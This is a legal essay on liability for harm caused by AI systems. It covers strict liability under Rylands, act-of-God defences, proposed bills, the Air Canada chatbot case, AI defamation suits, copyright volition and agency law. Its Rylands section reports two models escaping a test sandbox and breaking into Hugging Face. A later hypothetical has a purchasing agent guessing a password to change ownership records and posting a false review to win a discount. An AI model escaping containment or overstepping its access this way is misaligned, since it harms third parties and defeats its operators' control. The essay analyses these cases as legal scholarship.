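The test does not require land or an escape, but it requires physical harm, meaning injury to a person or damage to tangible property. Stolen data and lost profits therefore do not qualify on their own. Driving kills many people even when drivers take care, but it fails the second condition because almost everybody does it.

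Courts have read the first condition strictly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic and flammable chemical in a Chicago rail yard, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Posner refused to hold the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because he thought strict liability was for accidents that care cannot prevent, and careful maintenance and inspection of the car would have prevented this one.

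### Whether escaped software qualifies

The trader's purchasing agent would clearly fall outside both versions, because nothing escaped from the trader's premises, agents that order stock are ordinary business software, and the printers' owner lost goods that nobody had physically damaged.

A model that breaks out of a test environment is a better candidate. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a sandbox, an isolated computer system for testing, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, escaped software of that sort is "certainly" something likely to do mischief. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, makes a similar argument about American law in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), and thinks the industry's own warnings strengthen the case. For instance, Anthropic's October 2026 filing to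 sell shares to the public described extraordinary risks from its frontier models over many pages.

Those warnings would matter in England because *Cambridge Water* requires the type of harm to be foreseeable. A developer that isolates a model because it might attack other computers has foreseen that type of harm. The developer's ignorance of the particular flaw through which the model got out would not help it, just as the mill owners' ignorance of the passages under their reservoir did not help them.

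The rule's connection to land is a bigger obstacle, because a developer that rents servers from a cloud company may not occupy the land they stand on. The thing that escapes must also be the thing the defendant brought there. In *Gore v Stannard* (2012), a fire spread from a tyre business to the neighbouring property, and the claim failed partly because the defendant had brought tyres onto the land and only the fire escaped. A model that copies itself onto somebody else's machine has arguably escaped, but one that stays on its own server and sends out harmful commands may not have.

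Judges faced a similar difficulty with electricity. In *National Telephone v Baker* (1893), current from a tramway leaked through the ground and disturbed telephone lines. Mr Justice Kekewich was willing to apply *Rylands* to electric current, but a statute protected the tramway. In *Eastern and South African Telegraph v Cape Town Tramways* (1902), the Privy Council accepted that the rule could cover stray current, but rejected a claim over garbled messages on a submarine cable. The current had not damaged the cable, and an owner cannot increase a neighbour's liability by putting property to an unusually delicate use. So the intangibility of software probably does not rule out a claim under *Rylands*. The kind of loss is a more serious problem, because stolen passwords and wasted staff time are not damage to land. If an escaped model opened the valves at a waterworks and flooded the fields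 below, their owner would have a much more conventional claim.

In America the main obstacle to strict liability is the exception for activities in common usage. Desai accepts this, but suggests that it can be overcome for rogue AI that most people have no access to. The argument is stronger for an experimental model than for one on sale. Oddly, this means a developer could face strict liability while testing a model and then escape it by selling the model to a hundred million people. The law already exempts cars in this way, and the usual justification is that motorists expose one another to roughly the same risk. It is harder to say that the public exposes an AI developer to a comparable risk.

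### Surprising behaviour as an act of God

An operator whose agent does something bizarre might argue that it was an act of God. The classic definition comes from *Nugent v Smith* (1876), in which a mare died on a rough voyage from London to Aberdeen, partly from the weather and partly from her own frightened struggling. Lord Justice James defined an act of God as an event that arises directly and exclusively from natural causes, without human intervention, and that reasonable foresight and care could not have prevented. The carrier did not have to pay for the mare.

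Software fails the first half of this definition, however surprising its behaviour, because people write it, train it and switch it on. A frightened horse is a natural cause, and in *Carstairs v Taylor* Chief Baron Kelly thought even the rat in the gutter comparable to a hurricane, but nobody had made the rat or put it to work. Unpredictability would not satisfy the second half either. An operator who knows that an agent sometimes acts unexpectedly can reasonably limit its access, and *Greenock* suggests that a court would have little sympathy for one who did not.

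Natural events occasionally cause computer errors. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a candidate received 4,096 extra votes, which investigators attributed to a single bit that had flipped in the computer's memory, perhaps because of a cosmic ray. A cosmic ray would be a natural cause, but engineers have known about such errors for decades and build memory that corrects them. The act of God defence would therefore probably fail unless the equipment was as good as could reasonably be expected.

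The careful operator's case is really one of "inevitable accident", an event that reasonable care would not have prevented, whatever its cause. This defeats a negligence claim but is no defence to strict liability. The European Parliament made the same distinction in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Its suggested text excused operators for force majeure, a continental concept similar to the act of God, but did not let them plead that the system's autonomous activity caused the harm.

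### Arguments for strict liability

Because the existing rules cover so little, several scholars want a new one. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck proposes making manufacturers strictly liable when a driverless car crashes for reasons nobody can discover, even though he does not consider such cars abnormally dangerous and expects them to be safer than human drivers. He argues that the victim is blameless, that manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices, and that an expensive search for a defect nobody can find would benefit only the experts. If it is unclear which of the companies behind the car was at fault, he would have them share the cost as a common enterprise.

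This reasoning depends on the accident being inexplicable. Engineers can reconstruct many software failures from logs, and in those cases Vladeck's best argument no longer applies, although his arguments about blameless victims and spreading the cost still do.

*Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) argues that it can be fair to make someone pay who acted reasonably, which scholars who see tort as a way of righting wrongs have struggled to explain. Such a person may still have committed a wrong by delegating dealings with other people to something that cannot care about them. A human notices others, guesses what they will do and adjusts to avoid hurting them, whereas lit dynamite does not. Tilley would therefore apply negligence when AI assists someone who keeps control, as in a car that helps its driver, and strict liability when it replaces that person. The trader's agent replaced a clerk,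 so the trader would owe the full £10,000, just as if a careless clerk had made the mistake.

The comparison with dynamite is less convincing now. An AI agent in 2026 can read a complaint, work out who is about to suffer and change its plan halfway through a task, and this is much of what Tilley says machines cannot do. Tilley could reply that people owe each other human attention, however well a machine imitates it. But then the wrong has little to do with danger, and it is less clear why someone should pay more for delegating a task when doing so makes everyone safer.

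*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Steven Shavell, 1980) gives a different, economic reason. Negligence law controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. Suppose each order the agent places earns the trader 50p, reasonable checks cost 10p, and the agent's remaining mistakes cost strangers an average of 60p an order. Each order then leaves society 20p worse off on average. Under negligence, the trader makes the checks, owes nothing, earns 40p an order and places as many orders as it can. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of 20p an order, so it would use the agent less or find a better one. A court could in principle find it negligent to run the agent at all, but courts rarely have the information to judge how much of an activity is too much. This problem is greater for software than for most activities, because an operator can run thousands of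 copies of an agent at little extra cost.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying advanced AI should count as abnormally dangerous activities, which are subject to strict liability. But even strict liability deters poorly if the accident would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or would leave no working courts to award damages. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to catastrophe.

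In a hypothetical example, a developer's practices create a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 million. They also create a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 million accident that the developer could pay for. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident give the developer an expected liability of $10,000. If the court adds $100 million in punitive damages when that accident happens, the expected liability rises to $1.01 million, which equals the expected loss from both risks.

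The arithmetic is correct, but the result is proportional to the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. The award in this example is also a hundred times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

### Arguments against

Baris Soyer and Andrew Tettenborn would limit strict liability by type of loss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2022), they support it for death and personal injury, and propose a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation. They would leave everything else to existing law, because they do not think AI adds enough risk to justify a change. The owner of the printers would therefore have no new claim. This distinction makes some sense, as businesses can insure their stock and losing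 a printer is less serious than losing a leg. But it would also rule out strict liability when an agent wipes out a company's records, which may do far more harm than a minor injury.

A more general objection is that strict liability discourages useful activity. Commissioner Earl made this argument about boilers, and Bramwell replied that a machine is not useful if its profits cannot cover the damage it causes. That reply is weaker when much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, because the operator would then pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

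The case for strict liability is also weaker when software replaces people who are liable only for negligence. Suppose that human drivers cause ten accidents over a given distance, four of them carelessly, and that driverless cars would cause six over the same distance. If the cars' makers are liable for all six accidents and human drivers only for the four careless ones, the makers pay for more accidents even though their cars are safer. A legislature could correct this by making human drivers strictly liable too, but few proposals for AI liability go that far.

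Many lawyers think negligence is enough. The UK Human Rights Blog acknowledges the case for a new strict liability rule, mainly because claimants cannot look inside an AI system to prove what went wrong, but considers one unlikely in England. Most of the reported incidents could already support a negligence claim, and each makes the next easier to foresee. A developer that did not know in June what its models could do may have been careful, but will find that harder to argue after the models have done it. This reasoning is persuasive for repeated failures of the same kind, but negligence does little for the first victim, or for harm that occurs even when everyone takes the care that experience suggests.

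### Bills and drafts

The most direct proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a campaign group's model bill for states to adopt. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm even without fault. Developers could not plead that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, a defence that California's Civil Code section 1714.46 already rules out. In a one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release.

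The threshold is at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The law that applies to one death could therefore depend on how many other people died. Only developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, would be liable. Businesses that only use the models would be exempt from the Act, but not from negligence or other existing law. Someone who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

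The proposal in Congress closest to this is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced it, emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Targeted News Service reported that they released a discussion draft on 2 December. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so the Act is some way from being law.

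Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits strict liability, but it also fits negligence, because a developer can be careless about something it never intended. Whether someone injured by a carefully built model could recover compensation would depend on whether the final text lets the developer argue in its defence that it took reasonable care. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

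Other American proposals are milder or would reduce developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would impose a negligence-style duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety protocols and transparency reports. A negligent developer that met these conditions could then defeat a claim it would lose today.

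Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues also describe, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Licensing could revive the defence of statutory authority, since a developer might argue that permission to release a model covers harm that care cannot prevent. The hydraulic company in *Charing Cross* lost partly because its Act preserved liability for nuisance. The Future of Life Institute's model bill similarly preserves all existing claims.

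The European Commission did not take up the Parliament's request for strict liability. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept fault as the basis of liability and would only have made fault and causation easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have since brought renewed calls for liability rules, including for harm that a system causes during testing, before it is on the market.

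## Treating what the software did as the operator's own act

If software is only an instrument, like a pen or a telephone, then its acts are the operator's own. A claimant who persuades a court of this does not need a new strict liability rule, or a second wrongdoer whose conduct the operator must answer for. On this view, when the trader's agent told a carrier to collect the forty printers, the trader gave that instruction. The argument establishes only that the operator acted, so if the tort requires carelessness, the claimant still has to prove it.

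### An insurer and its computer

Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas let his State Farm car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and went to tell him about the accident. Dame collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office, but did not mention the accident or when he had received the money. The office entered the payment into its computer, which automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, three-quarters of an hour before the accident.

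State Farm waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that he had no cover. Under Kansas law, an insurer waives its right to refuse cover only if it intentionally gives up a right it knows it has. State Farm argued that it had no such intention because the reinstatement was the unavoidable product of a computer. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), Judge Murrah of the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held the company to the policy.

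The decision is narrower than that sentence suggests, and does not make companies responsible for everything their computers do. By Monday 6 October, State Farm's adjuster and its claims superintendent both knew about the accident, and the superintendent had warned the division that was processing the payment. The notice of reinstatement went out four days later. State Farm also conceded that nobody would have put the payment into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident. Murrah could therefore trace the output to human oversights, and he assumed that a computer does only what its programmers direct. When a software agent picks the wrong lot for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, there may be no human oversight to which a court can trace the error.

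### Electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) removed the need to find a human error of this kind, at least for contracts. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted it as model legislation for American states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. This is not an agent in the legal sense; the drafters' comments call it "a tool of that person". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using them. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters count the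 acts of a person's program as the person's own. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when stock reaches a set level, which is close to what the trader's agent does.

The drafters reasoned that people are responsible for the results of their tools because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". In 1999 they already foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts to interpret the definition to fit such programs, but did not indicate whether autonomy should make the user more or less responsible. A trader could argue that the reason for the rule disappears once a program plans its own steps. This argument seems weak in a contract dispute, because a supplier who receives an order cannot see how the buyer's software arrived at it.

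Some mistakes release people from these contracts. Under section 10, an individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from someone else's electronic agent can avoid being bound by the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error. To do so, the individual must report the error promptly, return the goods and have gained nothing from them. Section 10 allows this only for human errors. The general law of mistake applies to the electronic agent's own mistakes, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors.

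### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which was written with machine learning in mind. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they have not, the article attributes the system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

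UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the Model Law explains how to identify that person when several companies are involved in the system. A court should look for whoever has the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the system's individual steps. Once a court has attributed an action to someone, the guide leaves it to other law to determine whether that person is liable.

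Article 8 deals with surprises. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action, and
2. the other party knew, or should have known, that it was not expected.

Suppose the trader's agent offers £200 printers for £2 each and a dealer orders five hundred. The dealer must have realised something had gone wrong, so it cannot enforce the offer if the trader could not reasonably have expected it. If the agent had offered them for £170, the dealer would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the trader would have to deliver even if the discount surprised it. The rule puts the risk of the agent's odd behaviour on the user unless the other side is taking advantage of it.

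Article 8 is optional because some of the Model Law's negotiators feared that a special rule for machines would interfere with national contract law. Singapore's courts had no such rule when they decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made at highly abnormal prices.

Neither text helps the owner of the printers. The American Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and the Model Law applies only to making and performing contracts. The carrier could use such rules to charge the trader for the collection. The owner never dealt with the trader, so the owner has to persuade a court that the same reasoning applies in tort.

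### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out requests made after travel.

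Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the reduced fare later. Moffatt bought tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

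Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an inexpensive forum for small disputes, which decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In a now-famous phrase, tribunal member Christopher Rivers paraphrased this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and he called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada's actual argument was, if anything, stranger, because companies are routinely responsible for what their human staff tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it.

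That made the chatbot's answer Air Canada's statement, but Moffatt still had to establish negligent misrepresentation. This tort requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Moffatt had relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for the full fare. That reliance was reasonable because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

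The finding of carelessness is the least well-supported part of the decision. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers relied mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one page against another. A better-prepared defendant might have produced test results showing that its chatbot was almost always right about fares. The tribunal would then have had to decide how accurate a careful airline's chatbot must be.

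Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in fees brought the total to $812.02, in Canadian dollars. An arithmetical error seems to have reduced the award by $10, since Moffatt paid $1,640.36 for the two tickets and Rivers used $1,630.36.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because nobody established that the chatbot generated its own answers, and it could have been outputting an outdated script.

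The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about English law in its Legal Statement. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a court would probably treat a chatbot's answers on a business's website as the business's own, because a business normally represents that the facilities on its website have its authority. The Taskforce would look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, not in the answer itself. This approach is more precise than Rivers's. A&O Shearman adds that the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as having made the statement.

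The Taskforce also thinks that a business is less likely to be responsible for an answer clearly labelled as AI-generated and unchecked. If so, Air Canada might have avoided paying $812.02 by putting such a label under the chat window. It would be odd if an airline could invite customers to ask about fares and then avoid responsibility so easily. Even with a label, the business might still be making an implied claim about how well it had tested the tool.

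### False statements about people

Defamation is closer to the printers, because the person harmed may have had no dealings with the operator. The claimant must show that the defendant published the statement, that is, communicated it to someone other than the claimant. Under English law a publisher can be liable despite having taken care, unless a defence applies, so liability depends heavily on who published the statement. American claimants must also prove fault. A private person must generally prove negligence, and a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

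In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT wrongly responded that Mark Walters, a radio host associated with the foundation, had been accused of embezzling from it. Riehl learned within 90 minutes that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that OpenAI first asked Judge Tracie Cason to dismiss the case, arguing partly that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher. The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act had also treated software as a tool, but they held the person behind it responsible. OpenAI instead treated ChatGPT as the tool of the journalist who typed the question. Calling software a tool does not settle whose tool it is when a developer runs it and a customer gives it instructions.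 Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, in a one-page order with little explanation.

She ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on other grounds. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and did not believe what ChatGPT told him, so the output did not convey "actual facts" about Walters. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He also admitted he had suffered no loss.

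His main argument about fault, according to the ABA Journal, was that a prudent person would not release a system that invents statements about people. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would amount to strict liability. On actual malice, a commentary from the think tank AEI notes that there was no evidence anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. If that is the test, public figures will rarely win, because developers almost never know about a particular output before a user sees it.

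Goldman considers the case too weak to reveal much about the law. A stronger one is pending in Minnesota, where LTL LED alleges that a Google tool generated a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers cancelled contracts because of it. LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Unlike Walters, LTL LED claims that people believed the statement and acted on it.

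German courts have been more willing to attribute automated statements to the company. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google's autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, although Google had to act only after someone told it a suggestion was unlawful. In 2024 a court in Kiel held a business-information portal directly responsible when its software attached an official notice to the wrong company, because the portal had chosen to process such notices automatically.

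Two later rulings concern generative AI. The chatbot Grok falsely claimed on its own X account that the campaign group Campact received public money (Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI*). In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered Grok's developer, xAI, to stop spreading the claim, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure the chatbot does not repeat it. In *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the Munich regional court LG München I prohibited a search engine's operator from making or spreading several claims that had appeared in an AI overview, including that a company ran scams. Each breach could cost the operator up to €250,000.

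These rulings are orders to stop, which German law does not make conditional on fault. Damages usually require fault, so the rulings are better evidence of who must correct an AI system than of who must pay for harm it has already caused.

No UK court had decided a claim over AI-generated libel by November 2025, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, calls the identity of the publisher one of the most difficult questions in the area. The Taskforce's draft Legal Statement tried to answer it by distinguishing primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who pass on what others have created and have some statutory protection. The drafters were unsure which category the creator of an autonomous system would fall into. Their uncertainty is understandable, since no person, including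 the creator, composed the statement.

The final version drops the distinction. As Mishcon de Reya explain, the Taskforce now asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone is more likely to meet this test if they review the output before it appears, or deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A news site that publishes AI articles therefore cannot avoid liability by leaving them unchecked. Other users, however, have an incentive not to check the output, because reviewing it makes them more likely to count as its publisher.

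Developers are less directly involved in the publication but may still be liable. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the developer of a general-purpose model might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. It adds that the statutory defences are a poor fit for statements written by software. For example, one defence protects website operators who put the complainant in touch with whoever posted the statement, but it is unclear who that would be if software wrote it.

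### The volitional-conduct rule in American copyright law

American copyright judges have been much less willing to treat a machine's act as its operator's. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted parts of L. Ron Hubbard's works to an online discussion group. Netcom, an internet access provider, ran computers that automatically copied the messages, stored them for several days and passed them on. Copyright infringement requires neither intent nor carelessness, but Judge Whyte held that it does require "some element of volition or causation". He found none when someone else merely used Netcom's system to make a copy, and compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use.

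*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) extended this to a commercial recording service. Cablevision, a cable company, planned to let customers record television programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. When a customer pressed the record button, Cablevision's system would make and keep a copy for them. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copy. The judges distinguished a shop employee, who chooses to operate the copier when a customer requests a photocopy, from a system that obeys commands automatically without making any choice.

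By this reasoning, Air Canada could have argued that Moffatt typed a question, the chatbot answered automatically, and nobody at the airline acted. Rivers thought it obvious that the airline was responsible.

The best explanation for the difference is that in both copyright cases another human had chosen what to copy. Erlich picked the Hubbard texts and Cablevision's customers picked the programmes, so the judges were deciding which of two parties had made the copy. Moffatt chose only the question, so if a court had refused to attribute the answer to Air Canada, it would not have been anyone's act.

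Copyright law is also strict, so an operator can be liable without being at fault. A successful American claimant can ordinarily recover between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, without proving any loss. If every automatic copy had been Netcom's own act, Netcom could have owed such sums for messages it had no practical way to check. Negligent misrepresentation requires fault, so a tribunal can readily attribute a statement to a defendant and still excuse the defendant later for having taken care.

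Copyright owners can also sue a company for contributing to a customer's infringement. Whyte left that claim open because Netcom had allegedly done nothing after learning about the posts. The claim requires that the customer infringed. When software makes the choice, there may be no human infringer whom the company could have helped.

The Supreme Court's decision in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) suggests that the rule depends as much on policy as on the nature of acts. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet through thousands of tiny antennas, each assigned to one subscriber at a time. The majority held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, largely because its service resembled the cable systems that Congress had decided to regulate. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the subscribers chose the programmes and Aereo's equipment only responded.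 Lower courts have mostly kept the volition requirement since.

The trader could argue that this requirement also applies to conversion, since careful people can commit that tort, just as they can infringe copyright. But the photocopier comparison gives the trader little help, because the buyer only asked for printers, and the trader's agent alone decided whose printers to send.

### Acts the operator never invited

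The owner of the printers has a fairly good argument that the instruction to the carrier was the trader's act. The trader set the agent up to instruct carriers, and the agent did so, but with the wrong lot number. Similarly, if a label printer put the wrong address on a parcel, there would be little doubt about who had sent the parcel.

Suppose instead that the warehouse refuses to release the printers, and the agent guesses an employee's password and changes the ownership record. Air Canada had put its chatbot in front of customers to answer questions about fares, and State Farm had set its computer to reinstate policies, but the trader never offered or asked for anything like a break-in. Under the Model Law's wording, a court would have to decide what "purpose" the trader was using the agent for. The break-in is the trader's act if the purpose was to obtain printers, but probably not if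 the purpose has to be something more specific. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors but does not explain how specifically to describe the purpose, and contract disputes seldom depend on that.

The Taskforce's test for defamation has the same problem. To get a discount, the agent might post a false review accusing the warehouse of theft, even though the trader did not deploy it to publish anything and nobody at the trader checked the post. The warehouse could argue that the trader participated by running the agent, but by that reasoning every operator participates in everything its software writes. The warehouse would have a stronger case if the trader found out about the review and left it up.

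The trader would compare itself to the rider of the bolting horse in *Gibbons v Pepper*, although the agent, unlike the horse, was still working towards its user's goal. That difference is a reasonable ground for making the trader pay, but it has little to do with whether the break-in was the trader's own act. It resembles the reasoning behind vicarious liability, which can make employers pay even for acts they had forbidden. A supplier who trusted the agent might appeal to apparent authority, which protects people who reasonably rely on the appearance that someone is authorised to act for another. That doctrine would not help the owner of the printers, who had never heard of the trader or its agent and so had not relied on any such appearance.

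## Agency and vicarious liability for software

If a human clerk had guessed the warehouse password and changed the ownership record, the trader could be vicariously liable even though it never wanted a break-in. American lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Several scholars want courts to apply this rule, or a similar one, to software.

### How an employer becomes liable

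The claimant must prove three things, which Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, draws from the common law cases:

1. The wrongdoer was the defendant's employee.
2. The employee committed a tort.
3. The employee committed it within the scope of employment.

A client is not ordinarily liable for the torts of an independent contractor. Courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at who controls the work, who provides the equipment and who stands to gain or lose money.

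The employee remains liable, and an employer that has paid damages can in principle recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurers paid the father, then sued the son in the employer's name and got the money back.

Most of the difficult cases concern the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), Baron Parke told a jury that a master must pay for harm a servant causes on a detour while driving on the master's business, even against orders, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". Modern courts have read the scope of employment much more broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay because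 such damage was a characteristic risk of running ships, even though nobody could have predicted what this seaman would do. The government would not have been liable if he had damaged something in the street on his way back.

The Supreme Court of Canada asks whether the job materially increased the risk of the wrong. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), a children's home was liable for sexual abuse by an employee whose work gave him private, parental control over the children. In *Jacobi v. Griffiths* (1999), a recreational club was not liable for similar abuse because its activities took place in groups and its employee had enticed the children to his home.

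The employee's motive can matter too. An auditor with a grudge against the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a vendetta rather than his employer's business.

### Actual and apparent authority

An employee's power to bind the employer to a contract depends on authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. Apparent authority requires that the principal did something to create the appearance of authority on which the outsider relies.

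Suppose the trader appoints a clerk as head of purchasing and privately sets a limit of £180 per printer. The clerk agrees to pay £230. The clerk has no actual authority to do this, but a supplier who does not know about the limit can hold the trader to the price. The trader can then claim the extra £50 per printer from the clerk for disobeying instructions.

### Why software does not fit

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents (definition quoted in Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). Software does not meet this definition because it is not a person and, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, it cannot give the consent that agency requires. The Restatement's commentary treats computer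 programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways that nobody anticipated, so the claimant has to go back to arguing that the operator acted through a tool.

The same obstacle arises in tort, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce insists on a legal person who is itself liable. An AI system owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot breach one, and there is no wrong for which its operator could be vicariously liable.

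Whittaker explains that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful use of an AI system in the same way as for any other wrong at work. If a buyer at the trader's office had carelessly dismissed a warning that the lot belonged to somebody else, the owner of the printers could rely on the buyer's negligence. In the original example, no human saw the instruction, so there is no such employee.

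The requirement that the wrongdoer itself be liable is slightly too strict. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked for the same employer, and the husband's carelessness injured the wife. A wife could not then sue her husband in tort, but the Court of Appeal still made the employer pay. Vicarious liability can therefore apply even if the claimant cannot sue the agent or the agent has no money. But the husband had a duty to take care, and software has none. To extend vicarious liability to software, a court would need to find a substitute for that duty, but would not need to make software a legal person.

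### Proposals to treat software like an employee

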